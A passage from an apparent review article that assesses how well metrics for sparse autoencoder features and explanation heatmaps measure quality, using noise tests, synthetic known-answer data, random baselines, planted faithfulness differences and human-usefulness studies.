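The last column applies when someone runs a metric once on each of two autoencoders. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, the 95% threshold is 2.78 times $s\sqrt{2}$, or about $3.93s$. TPP at its default setting had a mean score of 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.010, so its threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the mean score.

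The autointerpretability score was much less noisy than one might expect, given that LLM-Score failed the test-retest check in Li and colleagues' study. Averaging explains at least part of the difference. If each feature's score had an independent error of about 0.06, the average over 1,000 features would have an error of $0.06/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.002, which matches the standard deviation Chanin found when he used the same 1,000 features in every run. A metric can therefore be steady enough to compare two dictionaries but too noisy to identify the most readable features within one.

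### Scores during training

A metric with a small standard deviation can still be unreliable, because the real differences between autoencoders may be small too. Chanin therefore trained his own autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and tracked their scores during training. An autoencoder should get better as it trains, so this also gave him a rough known answer to check the scores against.

One researcher trained four autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each, saving 28 checkpoints. Two used the BatchTopK design, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of tokens, and two used Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each to work by itself. Scores for sparse probing, sae-probes, autointerpretability and RAVEL disentanglement rose during training. SCR and TPP at top-500 fell for all four autoencoders. At the default top-10, TPP rose, but SCR still fell for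 both BatchTopK autoencoders.

TPP at top-500 passed the noise test fairly comfortably, with a standard deviation of about 3% of its mean, but it gives lower scores to better-trained autoencoders. Someone who checked only its repeatability would have missed this flaw and kept the metric.

Chanin also compared the differences between the four autoencoders with the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next. For reconstruction error, the differences were 14 times as large as the fluctuations. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for sae-probes and 1.8 for autointerpretability.

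Researchers usually want to detect smaller differences than these. Chanin trained another 12 Matryoshka autoencoders, using four settings of one parameter with three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the four settings clearly better than chance. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ and RAVEL disentanglement. For nine scores, a different setting ranked first in each random start, although Chanin notes that random rankings would often do the same. The metrics' rankings agreed moderately on the first four autoencoders, with an average correlation of 0.44, but hardly at all on the similar ones, with an average of 0.08.

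### Artificial activations with a known dictionary

Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an autoencoder's features could pass both tests. To find out whether a metric tracks quality, he needed autoencoders whose quality he could calculate.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a generator of artificial activations for this purpose. The version in the audit has 16,384 true features, each with a random direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length 1. For every sample, the generator decides which features are active and how strongly, and adds them up:

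$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset. Some features are active much more often than others. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as *terrier* implies *dog*. Siblings are never active together.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had room for 4,096 features, so he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. He also built an oracle whose features are exactly those 4,096 and always have the correct activations.

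Two scores describe how close an autoencoder comes to the truth. GT-MCC (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient) compares directions. It pairs each of the $m$ learned directions $\mathbf{w}_j$ with a different true feature $\pi(j)$, choosing the pairs that give the best total match, and averages the cosine similarities:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\cos\left(\mathbf{w}_j, \mathbf{d}_{\pi(j)}\right)\right|$$

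The pairing is one-to-one, so learning the direction for *dog* twice doesn't improve an autoencoder's score. The second copy has to pair with some other true feature, which it will match badly.

GT-F1 pairs each learned feature with the true feature whose activity it follows most closely and checks whether the two are active on the same samples. Suppose *dog* is active on 100 samples and the learned feature is active on 150, including 90 of those 100. Its precision is $90/150 = 0.6$ and its recall is $90/100 = 0.9$, so its F1 is $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.9/(0.6+0.9) = 0.72$. A feature with the right direction that is active too often would therefore have a high GT-MCC and a low GT-F1. The oracle scores 1 on both.

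Chanin then rebuilt sparse probing, TPP and SCR for the artificial data. A probing task might be to detect whether true feature 1,347 is active. It might also be to detect a combination of two or three features, since a human concept may not correspond to a single feature. He ranked the 35 autoencoders by each metric and by each ground-truth score, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the correlations with GT-MCC.

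| Metric | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing of combinations ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

At top-500, SCR tends to put the autoencoders in the wrong order. Even at top-10, where its correlation is respectable, it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. This may be because the oracle represents the unwanted attribute with only one or two features. Removing ten would then delete at least eight others, some of which the classifier may need. An autoencoder that spreads the attribute over ten features would lose fewer unrelated features. If that is right, the problem comes from removing a fixed number of features, and the idea behind SCR might still work with a better rule for choosing $N$.

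TPP was unrelated to GT-MCC at its default setting. Its correlation improved at higher settings, but Chanin also ran TPP on a negative control, the true features outside the 4,096 that the autoencoders had room for. If TPP measures how well an autoencoder isolates its features, its scores on these should correlate little with the autoencoder's quality. Instead, the correlation was +0.42 at top-10 and +0.71 at top-500, higher than for the features inside the dictionary.

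Sparse probing did best, but it saturates. When the task was to detect a single feature with $k=16$, almost every trained autoencoder exceeded 99% accuracy, although their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can identify a poor dictionary but does little to rank good ones.

Reconstruction error, which gave the clearest differences during training, also does poorly when tested against known answers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random features, some much rarer than others. They gave four autoencoder designs the right number of features and the right sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance, normally a fairly good reconstruction, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

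### Damaged autoencoders

Autointerpretability cannot be tested on the artificial data because the features have no text to describe, and RAVEL cannot be tested because there is no language model to edit. For these metrics, Chanin used a real autoencoder from Gemma-2-2B and damaged it in two ways. One version kept every feature's activation pattern but shuffled the directions the features add to the reconstruction, so the feature for *dog* might now add the direction for *Thursday*. The other replaced the learned weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold so that about as many features were active as before.

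| Metric | Intact | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, top-10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top-10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The shuffled autoencoder is useless for editing a model, yet it scores the same as the intact one on autointerpretability and both kinds of probing. Chanin counts this as a failure of the metrics, but it seems acceptable for a readability metric, because the *dog* feature is as easy to recognise as before.

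SCR and TPP did badly on the artificial data but pass this test, although TPP's pass is uncertain because its score for the intact autoencoder had a standard deviation of 0.029 between runs. Passing is a minimum requirement, since telling a working autoencoder from a broken one is much easier than ranking 35 working ones. The random version scored about 0.74 on both probing metrics. A reader who didn't know that the intact autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.88 might take 0.74 for a modest success.

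### Random networks

Comparisons with random weights have a longer history in research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network's weights contain whatever it has learned, so randomising them should change any map that explains the network. They compared maps before and after randomising all the weights at once, successive layers cumulatively, and individual layers separately. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels.

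Some popular methods produced much the same picture regardless of what the network had learned. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among them, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods tested fully passed. The maps could still look convincing because they traced the objects in the image.

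Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to autoencoder metrics in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the trained network, on the network before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

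A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder and tested them with fuzzing. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was wider in small models.

The high score may be a correct measurement of readability. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they became more abstract. In the randomised networks, most features still responded to only one or a few tokens in later layers. A feature that is active only on *the* is easy to describe, and the description should predict its activity very well. It would be a mistake to treat the score as evidence that the network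 had learned something, and Heap and colleagues warn against this.

A negative control is therefore only as reliable as the argument that the metric should find nothing in it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) similarly objects that the results of the original tests depend on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed because it gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks.

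Karvonen and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with the SAEBench metrics. Autoencoders from the trained network generally scored significantly higher than those from the random network, except on TPP. The researchers advise caution about the TPP result, because TPP measures drops in accuracy and the classifiers on the random network were much less accurate to begin with.

### Random dictionaries

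Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. The researchers tested three restricted versions. A frozen decoder has random directions that never change, and a frozen encoder has random activation patterns apart from a learned threshold. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and can move during training, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

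They trained all of these on 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. The BatchTopK results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

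Across all the models and designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested, fully trained autoencoders scored significantly better than random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The paper nevertheless concludes that random baselines match trained autoencoders, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. Those two baseline scores come from different baselines, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL, and neither does well on both metrics.

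The baselines are also less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a component of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ at right angles to that starting point, and training can point that component anywhere. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training could raise a feature's similarity to a real concept from 0.02 to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of lining up exactly with a given concept, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough for an edit to work.

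On autointerpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Chanin's shuffled autoencoder suggests that the scores are close because the metric doesn't use the decoder, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is a better control, and the metric did detect a difference there, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

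The results still show that a raw score means little without a baseline. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance, so the size of the dictionary alone can raise the probing score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder design show that it clearly beats the frozen versions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same rule to feature stability. In some short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between dictionaries from different random starts was within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries.

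### Planted differences

A random network gives researchers a case where there is nothing to find. To test whether a faithfulness metric gives the better of two explanations a higher score, they need to know which one is more faithful. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the higher score to the more faithful explanation in such a pair. A metric that assigned scores at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.5.

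Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created these pairs by editing the facts stored in a language model. The explanations are sentences giving a reason for the model's answer. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they inserted the claim that she is a researcher into one copy of the model and the claim that she is a lawyer into another. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation of the first copy's answer and an unfaithful one of the second's, although it is equally plausible for both.

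One study tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four kinds of question. No metric scored above 0.5 in all eight tests. Paraphrasing, which rewords the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was the most dependable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of them. Filler Tokens, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.82 on simple facts with Qwen but 0.28 with Gemma, so testing it only on Qwen would have made it look like a good metric.

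Diagnosticity counts only outright wins, so a metric that gives yes-or-no verdicts gets no credit when both explanations receive the same verdict. The Counterfactual Edits metric scored 0.000 in every test, probably more because of ties than because it rated unfaithful explanations higher. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens into a graded score, its result on simple facts with Qwen rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

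The method also depends on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did for simple facts, but did so in fewer than half of the cases for analogies about capital cities, perhaps because they had learned the real capitals too well. The study's highest score, 0.94, is hard to interpret because it comes from the analogy task, where the planted answer is in doubt.

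*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework for testing metrics without knowing which explanation is faithful. It disturbs the input or the model and measures how a metric's scores change. The scores should barely change after a slight disturbance and change noticeably after a severe one. The letter count would pass the first test and fail the second, because it doesn't depend on the model at all. Passing both tests shows that a metric responds to damage, which is weaker evidence than picking the right explanation from a pair.

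### Whether artificial cases resemble real ones

Artificial activations are built as sums of fixed directions, but real networks may represent some concepts differently, so a metric that fails on one kind of data could work on the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a minimum test, because an autoencoder design that can't recover features when all its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model. They add that the benchmark reproduces known problems of real autoencoders, including good reconstruction with poor features.

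The lower-bound argument works better for autoencoders than for metrics. SCR's low ranking of the oracle is evidence against using SCR on real models only if the cause of that ranking is also present in them. It probably is present if the cause is that SCR removes more features than the attribute occupies, since a real autoencoder may also represent gender with fewer than ten features. It may not be present if the ranking results from a peculiarity of the generator.

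Details of the generator affect the results. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants, in which features were active more or less often or varied more in strength. SCR's correlation with GT-MCC at top-10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He considers that too wide a range to be chance, but each variant had only five trained autoencoders, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues found a clearer case of a result that did not carry over to real activations. When all their artificial features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs almost none. On real activations, the frozen versions of TopK were as competitive as those of the other designs.

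SCR and TPP scores also fell during training on a real model, so the case against them doesn't depend on artificial data alone. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. The support for sparse probing is weaker, because only the artificial data could show that it ranks good autoencoders correctly.

For autointerpretability, the only known answers so far come from damaged or random autoencoders. The score fell from 0.79 to 0.69 when Chanin randomised the weights, a difference that is easy to detect. Two trained dictionaries may differ by only 0.01, which is less than the 0.016 that Chanin considers reliable from single runs. More runs would show whether such a difference is real, but not whether people would find the higher-scoring dictionary easier to understand.

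## The case for judging metrics by what they predict about use

People usually want an explanation for some purpose, such as predicting a model's mistakes or changing what it writes. Some researchers therefore judge a metric by whether its scores predict how well people or programs perform such tasks using the explanations. If high-scoring explanations help no more than low-scoring ones, the metric isn't valid for that purpose, even if it is repeatable and distinguishes a working autoencoder from a damaged one.

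Testing whether a metric predicts how well an explanation works in use assesses the metric's predictive validity. Agreement with ratings collected at the same time shows only concurrent validity, and a metric can have one without the other. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other. A metric that matched those ratings would have favored the aid that people performed worse with.

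### Scores on a question-answering leaderboard

Researchers often score an explanation by how closely it matches one that a person wrote or marked. Schuff and colleagues object that this assumes higher scores mean more benefit to users, which few studies have checked. In one study that did, the best of ten automatic scores correlated at only 0.29 with human ratings of quality. In another, the best of 11 correlated at 0.39, although two different human ratings correlated at 0.82 with each other.

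They ran their own test on HotpotQA, a benchmark in which a system receives a question and excerpts from ten Wikipedia articles. The system must answer the question and select the sentences that support its answer, which serve as the explanation. If the question asks how large the desert around the town of Ghanzi is, the right sentences are one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one that gives the Kalahari's size. The public leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which combines how much the system's answer overlaps with the correct answer and how much its selected sentences overlap with those that human annotators chose.

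Seventy-five crowdworkers judged ten real systems and five artificial ones, with five people per system. Among other things, they rated how usable the system was, whether its explanations helped them decide if an answer was correct, and whether its explanations helped them understand how the system reached that answer. Most of the Kendall correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5.

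Two of the artificial systems always gave the correct answer but supported it differently. One used exactly the sentences the annotators had chosen, and the other used every sentence in all ten excerpts. Their joint-F1 scores were 1.00 and 0.12, but their usability ratings were 0.83 and 0.86. With five raters per system, the two ratings are practically tied.

Schuff and colleagues also argue that a single score mixes several qualities. They used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. The automatic scores for answers fell into the same group as people's ratings of whether the answers were correct. For explanations, people's ratings of helpfulness, understanding and usability formed one loose group, while joint-F1 belonged to another that contained no human ratings. The grouping is tentative because the study covered only 15 systems, but a developer who raised joint-F1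 would have little idea which quality had improved, if any.

Their third objection is Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A score may track quality among the first systems on a leaderboard but stop doing so once developers design systems to raise it. When the researchers compared systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlations between joint-F1 and the ratings fell over time from moderate to weak, and some became negative. That fits Goodhart's law, but each comparison included only some of the ten real systems. The later systems may also have been more similar in quality, which would lower the correlations even if nobody had designed a system to raise the score.

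The study is mainly about concurrent validity, since nearly all of its human data are ratings. The exception is the time people spent on each question, which was only weakly related to any of the four groups of measures.

### People working with heatmaps

Two experiments from 2021 measured performance directly. Both studied heatmaps for image classifiers, so they are evidence about an older kind of explanation than autoencoder features.

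Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to predict a classifier's labels. In each of three rounds, a participant studied five images with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, heatmaps. The participant then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new images without heatmaps. The researchers hid the heatmaps because one that gave away the label would let people answer correctly without learning anything about the classifier.

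In the three scenarios, one classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, one distinguished the leaves of two plant families, and one often confused red foxes with kit foxes. For huskies and foxes, the classifier got half of the images wrong, so naming the right animal would predict its answer no better than guessing. The usefulness score is participants' accuracy with a heatmap divided by their accuracy without one. For Grad-CAM on huskies, accuracy averaged 82.5% over the three rounds, against 61.6% without heatmaps, which gives a score of 1.34.

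| Heatmap method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control (ignores the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Three methods helped significantly with huskies and three with leaves, but none helped with foxes. Colin and colleagues then compared these results with Deletion, a common faithfulness metric that removes the most highlighted pixels step by step and records how far the classifier's score falls. They found a weak and possibly negative relationship. Some of the methods that did best on faithfulness were among the least useful to people.

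This is imprecise because each scenario had only six methods. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of six items has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the experiment makes a close positive relationship unlikely but can't distinguish a weak one from a negative one. The rankings also changed between scenarios, so no fixed ranking of methods could have predicted both results. Saliency was joint last of the six methods for huskies and joint first for leaves, perhaps because its speckled maps are better suited to a classifier that uses fine details such as leaf veins than to one that uses a whole background.

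The researchers suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image a classifier uses but not which features it detects there. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, and the ears look much alike, people still don't know what to look for. The researchers also found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar, which supports this explanation. But they proposed it after seeing heatmaps fail, so it needs to be tested on new scenarios.

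Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether a classifier had labeled an image correctly. All of them saw the image, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap, and others also saw the three most similar training images with the same label. Half of the participants worked with everyday categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and half with dog breeds.

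The automatic scores in this study measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box a person drew around the object. The scores' Pearson correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for the other heatmap method on both image sets.

These results count against the overlap scores as predictors of usefulness, but provide little evidence about faithfulness metrics. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a faithful heatmap should highlight the snow and therefore score badly on overlap with the wolf. Noise may also have lowered the correlations. On average, only about two people saw each combination of image and heatmap, so the accuracy for a single image is a rough estimate. If the reliability of that estimate were 0.3, the highest observable correlation would be about 0.55, and an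 observed 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.40, which is still modest but no longer negligible.

### Autoencoder scores and downstream tasks

Researchers have mostly tested sparse autoencoders on automatic tasks instead of with human users. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers that use autoencoder features, a method called sparse probing, with classifiers that use a language model's activations directly. One task was to detect whether a headline had made the front page. For each of 113 datasets, the researchers picked the classifier that did best on validation data and tested it on new data. They did this first with the autoencoder classifiers among the candidates and then without them.

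Including the autoencoder classifiers slightly lowered average performance when data were plentiful, and did not meaningfully improve it when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer. In direct comparisons, they did no better than a simple classifier on the raw activations when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

That result is disappointing for autoencoders, but it is not yet evidence against the metrics. A metric could rank autoencoders perfectly by usefulness even if the best of them were no better than a simpler method. To test a metric, researchers have to compare autoencoders with one another.

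Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built from eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs produced slightly better classifiers, but the trend was not statistically significant. Karvonen and colleagues found that several designs intended mainly to improve reconstruction were hard to tell apart on SAEBench. The Matryoshka design reconstructed activations slightly worse at a given sparsity but did best on SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Since Chanin's audit casts doubt on SCR and TPP, the RAVEL result is the best evidence here that an SAE can be worse at reconstruction and better at a task.

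Training also favours sparsity, but less sparse autoencoders, which have more features active on each token, made better classifiers.

Two features from the study show that a description can make a feature seem more or less useful than it is. The description "mentions of living rooms" fits one feature well, and on English text the feature detected the phrase almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature does not respond to the French phrase. Another feature had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors" but identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, so someone choosing features by their descriptions would overlook it for that task.

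Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested an autointerpretability score directly. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and compared each one's score with how well its features could steer the model. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, in the hope that a feature for cake will make it write about cake. A language model then rated the text from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

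$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

which is low if any one of the ratings is low. Fluent text that follows the instruction but never mentions cake scores zero.

Across the 90 autoencoders, Kendall's tau between autointerpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there are no ties, the autoencoder with the higher autointerpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The association depended heavily on sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and slightly negative among the two densest groups. When the researchers compared only autoencoders of similar sparsity and averaged the results, tau was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero.

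Autointerpretability scores therefore predict steering performance to some extent, but not well enough to choose between two similar autoencoders. The true association may be stronger than the measured one. Most features steered badly, with average scores of only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so the real differences between autoencoders may have been small compared with the noise.

Wang and colleagues also looked for features that steer well. They amplified each feature, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and tested groups of features that caused large changes. Keeping the best group from each autoencoder at least roughly doubled the average steering score on all three models. The measure of change resembles Li and colleagues' faithfulness metrics, and it is reasonable that it helps predict steering, since steering also works by changing the output.

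The paper then claims that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the selected features, because tau fell to −0.07. But that figure relates the autointerpretability score to the percentage gain from selection, not to how well the selected features steer. Suppose selection raises one autoencoder's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.50. The second scores higher both before and after selection, but its percentage gain is smaller (150% versus 200%). Autointerpretability could therefore predict the final steering scores without predicting the gains.

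### Usefulness as a third construct

An explanation may fail to help even when nothing is wrong with it. Schuff and colleagues point out that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. Colin and colleagues give the extreme case of a complete list of a classifier's parameters, which is entirely faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the classifier's next answer. A faithfulness metric that gave this list a high score would be a good measure of faithfulness, even though it would predict usefulness poorly.

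How much an explanation helps also depends on the task. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw similar training images averaged 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the confidence score. On dog breeds, similar images lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, probably because they often showed a breed that a lay person couldn't tell from the right one. Those averages include images that the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind occurs, similar images gave the highest accuracy of any method, 82.9%.

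An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, people with heatmaps were 6 to 8 percentage points more accurate than the classifier alone with a confidence threshold, while people who saw only the confidence score were 4 points more accurate. One of the heatmaps came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. It may have helped people see what was in the photograph, but it couldn't show them how the classifier had decided.

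A thought experiment from Schuff and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. It starts with a faithful explanation of one system, then replaces the system with another that decides differently and leaves the explanation unchanged. The explanation is no longer faithful, but it is just as plausible. If both systems give the same answers on every test question, people will predict those answers just as well with the old explanation. Their performance would reveal the problem only on questions that the two systems answer differently, which may be the questions that matter most to someone auditing a model.

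Usefulness is therefore a third construct, alongside readability and faithfulness, and it depends on who is using the explanation and for what task. A metric that predicts how well engineers can steer a model may be the right one for choosing features to steer with, but predicting steering well doesn't establish that it measures faithfulness.

Researchers therefore also have to test predictive validity separately for each kind of user and task. Schuff and colleagues advise repeating the test over time, in case developers have started to optimise for the score. This is affordable for heatmaps, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method in one scenario at about $50, but testing thousands of autoencoder features on people would cost far more. Wang and colleagues avoided that expense by using language models as judges, but someone then has to check whether the models' judgements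 match people's.

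## How far agreement with human raters shows what a metric measures

Researchers usually validate a readability metric by correlating its scores with people's ratings of the same features. A high correlation is good evidence that the metric tracks whatever the raters were judging. Whether that was readability depends on what the raters saw and how the researchers worded the question.

### The ratings that Li and colleagues collected

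Li and colleagues recruited their three raters from their own institution and describe the raters' English as high-school level. For each feature, a rater saw ten 64-token passages with the feature's activations, the 20 tokens that most affected its activation, and the 20 tokens the model favoured most when the researchers forced the feature on. The rater then gave the feature its input and output scores.

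The instructions gave fairly specific criteria for readability. Tokens could belong together because they shared a topic (such as computer systems), a grammatical role, or a similar form (such as all being usable as suffixes). Raters had up to five minutes per feature, and Li and colleagues paid them for each feature they completed. The researchers meant this to encourage careful work, although paying by the feature also rewards speed.

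The raters still agreed closely, with Kendall's tau between pairs ranging from 0.74 to 0.81 for the input side and from 0.72 to 0.77 for the output side. If the ratings were normally distributed, a tau of 0.77 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.94, and the average of three raters would have a reliability of about 0.98 by the Spearman–Brown formula. This estimate is rough because scores on a five-point scale aren't normally distributed, but it suggests that noise in the ratings would hardly lower their correlation with a metric.

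The raters may still have been judging the wrong thing. All three had the same instructions and looked at the same words, so they could have made the same mistakes.

### A consistent metric that people disagree with

Four of the similarity metrics passed both reliability checks. The table shows their subset consistency (Cronbach's alpha) and their Kendall correlations with the human ratings.

| Metric | Subset consistency | Input ratings | Output ratings |
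|---|---|---|---|
| IN-EmbCos | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| IN-EmbDist | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| OUT-EmbCos | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| OUT-EmbDist | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

IN-EmbDist is slightly more consistent than IN-EmbCos but agrees much less with the raters, which the reliability checks could not have revealed. If there were no ties, IN-EmbDist would put about 60% of feature pairs in the same order as the raters, compared with 78% for IN-EmbCos and 50% for guessing.

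Li and colleagues don't explain it. A likely cause is that the distance between two embeddings depends on their lengths as well as their directions. The embeddings $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, but they are 2 apart. The embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6 but are about 0.9 apart, so the second pair is more similar by EmbDist. If length varies with something unrelated to meaning, such as how common a token is, IN-EmbDist would partly measure that. The two output metrics perform almost equally well, perhaps because the tokens that a feature promotes have embeddings of similar length. Comparing the lengths would test this.

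The output metrics are perfectly consistent across batches of text because the words a feature promotes when someone forces it on don't depend on the batch. The letter count would be just as consistent for the same reason, so this consistency is weak evidence of the metrics' quality.

IN-EmbCos has a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with the input ratings. Correcting for noise in both measures, using the rough reliability above, raises this only to about 0.70, which means that roughly half of the variation in the ratings has nothing to do with the metric. A second person is a much better guide to the first person's ratings than IN-EmbCos is. Li and colleagues recommend the cosine metrics as a cheap substitute for people in large-scale evaluations and still advise human evaluation for more rigorous work. That seems right for sorting thousands of features into rough groups, but it would be risky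 to rely on the metric to choose between two similar ones. (LLM-Score, which had failed the reliability check, agreed with the input ratings about as well as IN-EmbCos.)

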